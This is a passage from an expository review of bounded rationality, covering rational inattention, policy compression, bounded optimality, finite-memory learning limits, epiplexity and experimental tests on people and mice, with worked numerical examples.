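Letting the agent set its own default also removes an old objection to the logit rule. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The standard logit rule then gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the train becomes less likely even though the traveller has gained no meaningfully different option. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are the same treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

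The theory also predicts that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which is impossible in any model based on random errors. Suppose 80% of days are dry, and an agent with β = 2 can take a guaranteed 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 on wet days and nothing on dry ones. Checking the weather is not worth the effort, so the agent always takes the 0.5. Now add a third option that pays 5 on dry days and loses 5 on wet ones. Checking becomes worthwhile, and when the agent learns that the day is wet, it takes the bet it had never taken before.

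### Compressing a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a long series of decisions. Policy compression means finding the policy with the highest average reward among those whose policy complexity stays within a limit. Suppose a robot meets 1,024 equally likely situations and should brake in a quarter of them. Identifying the exact situation would take 10 bits, but a perfect policy has a complexity of only 0.81 bits, because the robot only has to distinguish situations where it should brake from those where it shouldn't. If its limit is below 0.81 bits and all mistakes are equally bad, it will brake too rarely, just as the lamp agent neglects green. If a missed stop is much worse than a needless one, it should err on the side of braking.

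The best way to compress therefore depends on what the agent loses from its mistakes. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, measures this loss by regret, the utility of the best action minus the utility of the action taken. In one example, an agent is 90% confident in each of two conclusions, but one rests on a clean source and the other on a fragile one. Acting on the first is worth 0.50 and acting on the second is worth −0.10, while checking first is worth 0.35 in either case. An agent that keeps only its confidence cannot tell the two cases apart. If they are equally common, it does best by always checking, which loses 0.075 on average, but it can avoid this loss by also keeping one bit to record whether the source is clean or fragile.

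If every situation has a single best action, the rate needed for zero regret is the entropy of the best action, which is 0.81 bits for the robot. Low average regret also limits how often an agent can make serious mistakes. If an agent's average regret is 0.01, at most 2% of its decisions can have a regret of 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.01.

Walsh acknowledges that the mathematics is standard. For a single decision, as in the lamp example, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average utility, because the best utility available in a situation does not depend on the agent's policy. Minimising regret gives a different result from methods that try to reconstruct the situation faithfully, since these may use bits on details that don't affect the action.

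Over a series of decisions, however, a detail that is irrelevant now may matter later. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) therefore measures the difference between two situation-action pairs by both their immediate rewards and the value of what follows. It sets separate limits on the information kept about situations and about actions. In walking, for instance, "move the free leg forward" means the right leg when the left is on the ground and the left leg when the right is. An agent that can relabel its actions this way can treat the two situations as one.

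Rosas's agent starts with a coarse description of its task and refines it once the error from incomplete learning is smaller than the error from the coarseness. He proves that the error in the agent's estimates of value is at most the sum of these two errors divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. This multiplies the sum by 10 when γ = 0.9 and by 100 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for an agent that gives distant rewards a lot of weight. In simulations of small tasks, he reports nearly optimal performance even when the description is substantially compressed.

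Abin and colleagues study problems in which the loss from an action depends on the previous action. For example, an animal that has just searched for food may be less hungry but thirstier, which changes the value of finding water. The simple formula for *R(D)* doesn't apply here, so Abin and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the rate instead.

### Situations that look alike

Regret reflects how similar two situations are in their consequences, but neither regret nor mutual information reflects how similar they look. Suppose an agent sorts four equally common rods, 10, 11, 12 and 13 centimetres long, into two groups. Separating the two shorter rods from the two longer ones takes 1 bit. Separating the 10 and 12 from the 11 and 13 also takes 1 bit, even though the agent has to tell every rod from its nearest neighbours.

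Suppose people see 100 dots, some red and some blue, and win a prize for saying correctly which colour is more common. The exponential rule predicts that they will be just as accurate with 51 red dots as with 90, because a situation affects the choice only through the utilities of the actions, and these are the same in both cases. Yet 90 red dots are obviously easier to judge.

The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy trace this prediction to a property they call invariance under compression. If two situations give the same payoff for every action, merging them does not change what the agent does. They describe a broader family of cost functions that still depend on how much the agent reduces its uncertainty, but can measure uncertainty with something other than entropy. Under some of these functions, certain pairs of situations are harder to tell apart than others.

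Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford build similarity into the information cost. They group situations into overlapping neighbourhoods, calculate the cost of telling situations apart within each one, and add up the results. If each pair of adjacent rods forms a neighbourhood, separating short from long requires telling apart only one pair. The alternating sort requires telling apart all three, so it costs three times as much. With the dots, a sudden switch from "blue" to "red" at the halfway point has a high cost, so accuracy rises gradually as the difference grows.

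These alternatives describe perception more realistically but require more assumptions. A researcher using mutual information has to choose only a value for β, while one using a neighbourhood cost must also decide which situations are neighbours and how hard each group is to tell apart. With enough freedom in those choices, a researcher could fit many patterns of behaviour after the fact. The extra detail adds little for a red and a green lamp, because there is only one pair to distinguish. It matters most when situations lie along a scale, such as length, brightness or price.

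## What do computing time and memory buy that bits do not measure?

Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit primes, publishes only the product, and asks whether the second-to-last digit of the smaller prime is odd or even. The answer contains at most one bit, as the colour of the lamp did. An agent can read the lamp at a glance, but no known method would recover the primes on an ordinary computer within a lifetime. Yet an agent that always answered such questions correctly would have a policy complexity of about 1 bit, the same as an agent that always pulled the right lever.

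In Shannon's theory, a person who has seen the product of two primes has no uncertainty about the primes, because the product determines them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute this odd result to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. A theory without that assumption needs to limit or penalize computing steps and memory separately.

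### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald began to treat each computation as an action with its own value. A computation helps the agent only if it leads to a better action, so its value is

$$\text{value} = E[U(\text{action chosen afterwards})] - E[U(\text{action chosen now})] - \text{cost}$$

Suppose an agent is about to take an option worth 10. A second option is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, and a calculation would show which. Half the time the agent would switch and gain 4, so the calculation is worth 2 before accounting for the time and memory it uses. A third option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. Calculating which would yield one bit, just as the first calculation does, but this calculation is worth nothing because the agent would take the 10 either way.

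Estimating the value of a computation takes computation too, as all metareasoning does. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a way to prepare part of the estimate in advance so that the agent can judge individual computations quickly. They consider such methods useful approximations but see no reason to think they are optimal. One difficulty is that two computations can be valuable together even if neither has value alone.

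### How many samples are enough?

An agent can decide by imagining possible outcomes and acting on them. The psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues studied how many of these imagined samples an agent should draw. Suppose option A has a 0.8 probability of being right and option B has 0.2. The agent cannot access these probabilities directly, but each sample it draws has an 80% chance of being A.

An agent that follows one sample chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If it draws three samples and follows the majority, it chooses A with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

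| Samples | Chance of choosing A | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 78.0% |
| unlimited | 100% | 80% |

If a right answer pays €1, the first sample is worth up to 18 cents. The second is worth nothing unless more samples follow. If it agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the agent has one vote for each option and does no better than with the first alone. An agent that valued samples one at a time would therefore always stop after the first.

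The second and third samples together add 5.76 cents, so always drawing both is worthwhile only if each costs less than about 2.9 cents. An agent can do better by skipping the third sample whenever the first two agree, which happens 68% of the time. It then draws 1.32 extra samples on average, and the break-even price rises to 5.76/1.32, or about 4.4 cents. At any price between 4.4 and 18 cents, one sample is best.

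Vul and colleagues emphasised time, because an agent that decides faster can make more decisions. Suppose each sample takes a tenth of a second and the rest of the decision takes one second. In a minute, the agent gets 30 right answers by guessing, 37 by following one sample and 34 by always drawing three. Always drawing three gives more right answers per minute than drawing one only if the rest of the decision takes more than about 2.3 seconds.

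The relative entropy from a fifty-fifty default is 0.28 bits for following one sample, 0.52 bits for following the majority of three, and 1 bit for always choosing A. Going from 0.52 bits to 1 bit requires an unlimited number of samples.

The case for a single sample depends on the payoffs. Suppose a €1,000 accident has a 1% chance of happening and a €5 precaution would prevent it. A single sample misses the accident 99 times in 100, so an agent that follows it loses €9.95 on average, nearly twice the price of the precaution.

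### Choosing a program

Under bounded optimality, the designer avoids some of these difficulties by choosing the agent's program in advance. Perfect play at chess is computable, but Russell and Subramanian do not count it as feasible, because a program that calculates every line to the end might take 10^50 times too long. They define the best program for a given machine as

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

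Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is program *l*'s average utility on that machine across the environments **E**. The formula has no separate term for computing time, because a program that computes for too long obtains less utility.

In one example, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. At the deadline, the machine takes the best action recommended by any procedure that has finished. If it has exactly ten seconds, running the slowest procedure alone yields 0.7. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, that procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time and yields 0.21 on average, while the five-second procedure yields 0.25.

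Running all three procedures, fastest first, also earns 0.25. The early answer helps if the deadline comes soon, but producing it delays the better ones, and here the two effects cancel. If the fastest procedure took one second instead of two, the sequence would earn 0.30.

Russell and Subramanian prove that when an answer instead loses a fixed amount of value each second, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus the value lost while it runs. A designer could use this result to choose among the sampling procedures above, so the agent would never have to consider how many samples to draw. At 10 cents a sample, "draw one and follow it" earns 58 cents, compared with 50 for guessing and 44 for always drawing three.

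Its designer, however, faces a much harder search. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best one for chess. They therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program on hard enough problems. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein considers bounded optimality so hard to achieve that he prefers metareasoning.

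Psychologists can use the same idea in reverse to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, researchers first specify the problem a person is solving, then list the mental operations available and the resources each one uses. They work out the best procedure under those assumptions, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the match is poor. Researchers can adjust these assumptions, like the information costs discussed earlier, to fit almost any behaviour, so the method is more convincing when they measure the resource use separately.

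### A memory that can hold the answer but not find it

Suppose an agent must work out whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The two are equally likely, and the agent can watch as many tosses as it likes. The answer fits in one bit of memory, but an agent with only one bit can do no better than remember the latest toss and guess from it, which is wrong 40% of the time even after a million tosses.

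Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the lowest error an agent can approach with *m* memory states and unlimited data. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, it is

$$P_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

where γ compares the strongest evidence that one observation can give for the first hypothesis with the strongest it can give for the second. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the 60% coin, and tails is 1.5 times as likely with the 40% coin, so γ = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

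| Memory states | Bits of memory | Error of a simple counter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% | 23% |
| 8 | 3 | 16% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.8% | 0.2% |

The simple counter moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, unless it is already at the end in that direction. It guesses the 60% coin when it is in the upper half of its states. Many of its errors occur in the middle states, where the evidence is weak. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) explains how Hellman and Cover improved the counter by making the end states hard to leave. When a toss would move the counter out of an end state, it moves only if a second, very unlikely random event also occurs. With four states and a 1% chance of that event, the error falls from 31% to 23.0%, just above the limit of 22.9%. Making the event rarer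 brings the error closer to the limit, but the counter then takes longer to settle.

The limit arises because neighbouring states cannot differ much in the evidence they represent. Each state has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the agent is in that state with one coin than with the other. Hellman and Cover proved that, when the states are ordered by this ratio, it changes by at most a factor of γ from one state to the next, and so by at most γ^(m−1) across all *m* states. If the agent divides this range evenly between the two coins, one end state can favour the 60% coin by 1.5^(m−1) to 1, and the other can favour the 40% coin by the same amount.

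A small memory may be useless if one hypothesis starts out more likely. Suppose the 60% coin is four times as likely as the other. Two states can shift the odds by a factor of at most 2.25, too little to overturn odds of four to one, so the agent should ignore the tosses and always guess the 60% coin, which gives an error of 20%. By Hellman and Cover's general formula, a third state lowers the error only to 19.7%.

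The result also depends on the agent using the same rule at every toss. Berg and colleagues report that if the rule can change with time, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. In an earlier four-state scheme by Cover, the agent looks alternately for unbroken runs of heads and of tails, and changes its guess when it finds one. The required runs slowly lengthen, so misleading runs eventually stop occurring while correct ones continue. But the agent has to know how many tosses have passed, and the clock that counts them needs more and more memory. Berg and colleagues therefore restrict their survey to agents with fixed rules.

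Random moves can also replace a lot of memory. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any memory size, there are problems on which a two-state agent that uses randomness is almost always right, while every deterministic agent of that size does barely better than guessing. But Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that the memory saved on any one problem is limited, because a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the missing randomness, however large the memory is.

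### Learning a secret from its parities

In the coin problem, a few extra bits of memory greatly reduce the error. In other problems, an agent with too little memory learns almost nothing until it has seen an extremely large number of examples.

Suppose a learner must discover a secret string of *n* zeros and ones. Each example gives a random set of positions and whether the number of ones in them is odd or even. If positions 1 and 2 contain an odd number of ones, and positions 1, 2 and 3 contain an even number, then position 3 must contain a one. The learner can recover the whole string from little more than *n* examples by combining them in this way, a method called Gaussian elimination. But it has to store up to *n* equations, each about *n* bits long.

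The learner could save memory by testing one candidate string at a time against new examples. It then needs little more than *n* bits, but there are 2^n candidates. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*.

For a secret of 1,000 bits, a compact form of elimination that Raz describes uses about 250,000 bits of memory. Berg and colleagues' version of the theorem shows that a learner with fewer than 40,000 bits needs at least 2^40 examples, or about a trillion, even though 40,000 bits could hold the secret forty times over. Each example provides at most one bit about the secret, and a little over a thousand examples normally determine it, but a learner with so little memory cannot keep enough information from the examples to combine them.

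Raz's proof treats each memory state as a set of equations that the learner knows. To reach a state with many equations, the learner must repeatedly receive an example that happens to fit that set. Each such coincidence is exponentially unlikely, and the learner needs a number of them proportional to *n*. The chance of reaching any one such state is therefore about 2^(−*cn*²) for some constant *c* > 0, and a small memory has too few states for the learner to be likely to reach any of them. The hardest part is showing that an arbitrary memory, which need not store equations, behaves enough like one that does.

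Faster computation does not help, because the theorem already allows the learner unlimited computation between examples. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees each example only once unless it stores it, but *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Garg, Raz and Tal that covers learners who read the same examples twice. If their memory grows more slowly than n^1.5, the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the square root of *n*. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), Raz's bound holds even when the learner only has to learn the parities approximately.

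Raz points out that the same difficulty can protect messages. Two people who share a secret string can use its parities to encrypt one bit at a time, and an eavesdropper with too little memory cannot work out the string. The method's security does not depend on any unproved assumption about hard problems, but the method needs long keys. Against an eavesdropper with 5 gigabytes of memory, the key would need about a million bits, and each encrypted bit would take about a million steps.

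### Structure and apparent noise

Finzi and colleagues use limits on computing time to redefine what counts as information in the first place. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks like noise to that observer.

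A long run of alternating zeros and ones has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity, because a short program predicts all of it. A series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every series the same probability.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string of bits that looks random. If it turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the output. But an observer without time to search the 2^128 possible seeds sees about a million bits of noise. Assuming that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for observers whose computing time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. For such an observer, a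 fixed computation can therefore create information, even though it cannot increase Shannon entropy.

Computation can also create structural information. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, using three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Under rule 15 the models learned quickly, so the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data was practically all noise. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which indicated high epiplexity.

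The order of the data matters too. Two primes and their product have the same Shannon entropy in either order, but the product is easier to predict from the primes than the primes are from the product. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the moves listed either before or after the final position. Putting the final position first made the data harder to predict, but the models extracted more structure from it. With little computing power the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns common to both orders.

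Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simpler method adds up, over the course of training, how far the network's prediction error is above its final level. If the error falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method, which measures how much information one network must receive to learn from another, usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

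The estimates go well beyond what the theory guarantees. Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length, which is very little structure for a large dataset. They also warn that high epiplexity does not make data useful for any particular task. A model could extract a lot of structure from chess games and still learn nothing that helps it translate French. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring a learner's efficiency as its epiplexity divided by the energy it uses.

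### Games in which thinking has a price

In a game, each player's best strategy depends on the other's, so penalizing computation can change the outcome for both. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied games in which players choose programs, and the resources each program uses reduce its player's payoff. They asked whether such games still have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

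Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if there is a penalty for randomising, however small. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Without the penalty, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Now suppose that 0.1 is deducted from the payoff of a player who randomises, but not from that of a player who always makes the same move. A player who randomises earns the average of what the chosen moves would earn, minus 0.1. At least one of those moves does as well as the average, so the player gains by always playing it. But if each player sticks to one move, at least one of them is not winning and gains by switching to the move that beats the other's.

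In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty for using memory can have the opposite effect and help the players cooperate. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If they play exactly 100 rounds, both should defect in the last, since neither can be punished afterward. Both should then defect in round 99, because nothing they do there affects the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

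The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it needs one bit of memory. In a 100-round game, the best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 2 more points than cooperating throughout. But that player has to count the rounds, which takes 7 bits. If a player loses no points for the first bit and more than a third of a point for each of the other six, counting loses more points than it gains. Tit-for-tat is then a best reply to itself, and both players cooperate in every round.

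This equilibrium depends on the first bit of memory not reducing a player's payoff. If even that bit reduces it, a player facing tit-for-tat can earn just as much without memory by always cooperating, and the opponent should then always defect. A limit on memory avoids this problem because bits within the limit don't reduce the payoff. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

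## Do people and animals decide as these theories predict?

Rational inattention theory assumes that people use their attention only as far as it is worth the effort. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested this in four experiments with students in New York. The students looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. They had no time limit and could not leave early by finishing sooner, so anyone willing to count the balls could be right every time, but very few did this.

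### A new option can draw attention to an old one

In the first experiment, 28 students saw either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. They could take a guaranteed 50 points or an option that gave 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls but only 30 or 40 if there were 49. Points raised their chance of winning $20. Counting the balls brought little benefit, and when there were 51 red balls the students chose the second option only 28% of the time.

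Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made counting worthwhile, and a student who found 51 red balls would learn that the second option was best. When offered all three options, the students chose the second one 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls.

Matějka and McKay had predicted this pattern. It can't arise if people misjudge each option at random, or if they always see the balls equally clearly. Only seven students faced each set of payoffs, but 39% of the students individually showed a statistically significant effect.

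### Attention rises with the stakes, but slowly

In the second experiment, 52 students again had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a chance of winning $40, and each student answered 50 times at each level. The table compares their accuracy with two versions of rational inattention, both starting from the observed accuracy of 67% at 5 points.

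| Points for a right answer | Observed accuracy | Fixed cost per bit | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 67% |
| 70 | about 72.5% | 99.995% | 67% |
| 95 | 75% | 99.9999% | 67% |

If each bit of information has a fixed cost, the odds of being right grow exponentially with the reward. An accuracy of 67% means odds of about 2 to 1, so a reward 19 times as large should raise the odds to roughly 700,000 to 1. The students' odds rose only to 3 to 1, which rules out a fixed cost per bit. Their answers also rule out a fixed capacity, because they used more information for the larger reward, about 0.19 bits per answer instead of 0.09.

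Averages could exaggerate the failure, because a group made up of people who always guess and people who always count will hardly respond to rewards. Dean and Neligh found some students of both kinds, so they compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than it would with a fixed cost per bit in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in only 8. The data fit better if the cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the mutual information, in which case doubling the information multiplies the cost by about 19.

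### When people should stop looking

An agent should ignore a lamp that is nearly always red. The third experiment tested a similar prediction. The 54 students earned $10 for telling 47 red balls from 53, and knew beforehand that the probability of 47 was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Suppose that when the two numbers are equally likely, a student looks just carefully enough to be 70% sure before answering "47". If 47 is 75% likely from the start, the theory predicts that this student will answer "47" every time without looking.

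About 30% of the students who, according to the theory, should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those who should have kept looking. The theory was right about who was more likely to stop, but most of the students who should have stopped still gave the other answer at least occasionally. The students did take the probabilities into account, and few chose an answer that was clearly worse given what they seemed to know.

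The fourth experiment tested whether people find similar situations harder to tell apart. The number of red balls varied around 50, from 41 to 60 in the widest version. The 23 students chose between an option that paid at 50 or below and one that paid above 50, and earned $10 for choosing correctly. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the halfway point. If the cost depended only on mutual information, they would have been as accurate at 51 as at 60. Dean and Neligh also fitted several models to each student's choices. Models with Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood costs fitted best for 73% of students, and plain mutual information fitted best for 17%.

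### Habits, and what happens to them in a hurry

Policy compression also predicts which mistakes people will make. An agent that can use only a little information about its situation stays close to its average behaviour, so its mistakes should tend to be the actions it takes most often. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this on 200 people online. On each trial, a person saw one of three pictures and had two seconds to press one of three keys. They learned by trial and error which key was best for each picture.

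In one task, people had to press a different key for each of three pictures. One picture appeared 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. When people made a mistake on a rarer picture, they pressed the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, although both were equally bad choices. The bias was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer pictures) and was absent when all three pictures were equally common.

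In another task, one key won every time for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that always won. People preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation. The theory predicts a preference in this direction, but a stronger one. Pressing the shared key on every trial wins every reward and takes zero bits of information about the picture, so a perfectly compressed policy would never use the other keys. People may have used them partly because they had to learn which keys won. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that most people earned less than the best possible reward for the information they used.

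The third task tested time pressure. Two pictures had the same best key, and the third had a different one. Cutting the time limit from two seconds to one lowered policy complexity and average reward by about half a standard deviation. With less time, people pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong, but their mistakes on the other two did not increase significantly. If time pressure had simply made people clumsier, mistakes should have increased for all three.

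Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned which key to press for different numbers of pictures. If people spread a fixed amount of information over more pictures, they should rely more on habit. Their mistakes favoured the most common key at every number of pictures, but this bias grew only slightly, and perhaps not steadily, as the number increased.

### Slower responses for complex policies

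In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that people's average response time rose roughly in a straight line with the information needed to choose a response. Going from two equally likely responses to four should therefore add about as much time as going from four to eight, since each step adds one bit. Lai and Gershman extended this idea to single trials. In their model, the response time depends on

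$$\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(a)}$$

where *p(a | s)* is the probability of pressing key *a* for picture *s*, and *p(a)* is the probability of pressing it overall. If someone presses a key 90% of the time for one picture but 30% of the time overall, the cost is 1.1 nats. If they press it 60% of the time overall, the cost falls to 0.4 nats and the response should be faster.

People with more complex policies did respond more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. The rival learning models, which put no penalty on policy complexity, predicted the opposite. But policy complexity alone did not fully explain response times. In some conditions people became faster with practice even as their policies became more complex, so Lai and Gershman added a second term for a person's remaining uncertainty about which key to press.

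Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to long sequences of decisions. Their simulated agent learns to cross a frozen lake with holes in it or walk along a cliff, and it loses reward whenever it departs from its usual mix of moves. They set its reaction time in each place to a small constant plus the relative entropy between its policy there and that usual mix. The penalty for departing from the usual mix made the agent faster overall, but it was still slow near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a mistake would lose it a lot of reward.

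This is only a prediction about people, because Wu and Sims did not fit their model to human data. They chose the constant and the time per nat arbitrarily. They also calculated the reaction times from the information cost, so the two had to rise together in the simulation. A test would need to compare the predicted reaction times with people's, trial by trial.

### Mice at a wheel

*Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes an experiment in which mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right, and earned water when they were correct. The pattern was sometimes faint, and in some blocks of trials a correct answer on one side earned twice as much water. A mouse that is 60% sure the pattern is on the less rewarding side should choose the other side, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. A bias towards the more rewarding side could therefore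 come from an information cost or from choosing sensibly when the pattern is hard to see.

Brain recordings provide evidence that can't be obtained from choices alone. Brain cells release the chemical dopamine in response to rewards, and it is involved in learning from them. In one study of mice, these responses were weaker when a mouse's policy was more complex. We would expect this from Lai and Gershman's learning model, in which the agent subtracts the information cost of each action from its reward before learning from the result.

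### Could any behaviour contradict the theory?

A common objection is that a theory with a free parameter for effort can fit almost anything. The less attention people give, the more effort a researcher can assume it took.

But no cost of attention can explain some behaviour. Suppose a student answers correctly 80% of the time when a problem is worth 5 points and 70% of the time when it is worth 95 points. The student's expected total from one problem of each kind is 4 + 66.5 = 70.5 points. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise it to 3.5 + 76 = 79.5 points for the same total effort, so no cost function can justify the original choice. Caplin and Dean (2014) developed a general test of this kind in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. Dean and Neligh applied this test to students, along with a check that they used their information sensibly,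 and 81% showed no significant violation of either.

That is a real test but an easy one to pass, since it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as rewards rise. The version with a fixed cost per bit makes much sharper predictions, and the experiments contradict them. The more flexible versions fit better, but their parameters differ between experiments. In the model that raises mutual information to a power, the best-fitting power was 4.2 for the experiment that varied rewards and 0.94 for the one that varied the number of red balls. The second experiment used different students, and because it never varied the reward, it probably could not determine the power precisely. Still, a researcher could not have used either fit to predict the results of the other experiment.

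*A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* criticises earlier models of memory for fitting a separate capacity for each number of items without explaining why it should change. Lai and Gershman partly avoid this problem by fitting most parameters once per person across all three tasks. They also found that people who used more information in one task tended to use more in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. However, their preferred model has ten parameters for each person, including a separate capacity for the one-second time limit, so the fall in complexity under time pressure is weak evidence for it. Better evidence is that habit increased mistakes on one picture but not on the other two, which the theory predicts from the way the pictures share keys.

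### Rules of thumb

Another objection is that people follow simple rules instead of optimising, as Gigerenzer's work on heuristics suggests. Such rules could produce many of these results. A student who counts 83 of the 100 balls and goes with the majority can tell 49 red balls from 51 about 67% of the time, and counting a little over 90 raises this to about 75%. The rule "count until bored, but be more patient when the reward is large" would therefore match the average accuracy in the second experiment. The rule "if unsure, press the key that wins most often" would produce the habits that Lai and Gershman found, and a shorter time limit would leave people unsure more often.

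Dean and Neligh reply that satisficing is optimal under a particular cost of information, which makes it a special case of rational inattention. The two explanations are therefore compatible, but this reply also weakens the claim that people optimise, because a cost chosen after the fact can make almost any rule optimal.

The experiments do exclude some rules. A rule that ignores the stakes cannot explain why accuracy rose with the reward, and a rule that judges each option separately cannot explain why adding a third option doubled the popularity of the second. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. Lai and Gershman's preferred model includes an aspiration level for reward, much like Simon's. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) proposes that people first think of a few generally good actions and then compress a policy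 over those alone.

### What choices can reveal

Choices can put limits on how much reward people need to attend more closely, even when they do not reveal the process behind that attention. If we treat the average student in the second experiment as one person, that student did not make the extra effort to go from 67% to 75% accuracy when it would have earned 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points, but did when it earned 0.08 × 95 = 7.6 points. The student must therefore have needed a gain of between 0.4 and 7.6 points to make the effort, and the results for the other two rewards narrow this range to about 2.5 to 5 points.

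These limits apply to the total cost, whatever it consists of. The figures would be the same whether the student disliked concentrating, found counting dull or wanted a rest between screens. Lai and Gershman likewise could not tell whether a person's policy complexity reflected a limit on that person's ability or the amount of effort the person chose to make. They also could not tell whether time pressure led people to learn simpler policies or only made it harder to use the ones they had learned.

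Researchers can learn more by recording what people look at and in what order. Dean and Neligh describe a 2006 experiment in which Gabaix and colleagues did this to test a model of people who plan their search only a short way ahead. But nobody could readily work out the best search order for that task, so it was hard to tell whether the short-sighted model described people better than a fully rational one.

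## How much energy must information processing use?

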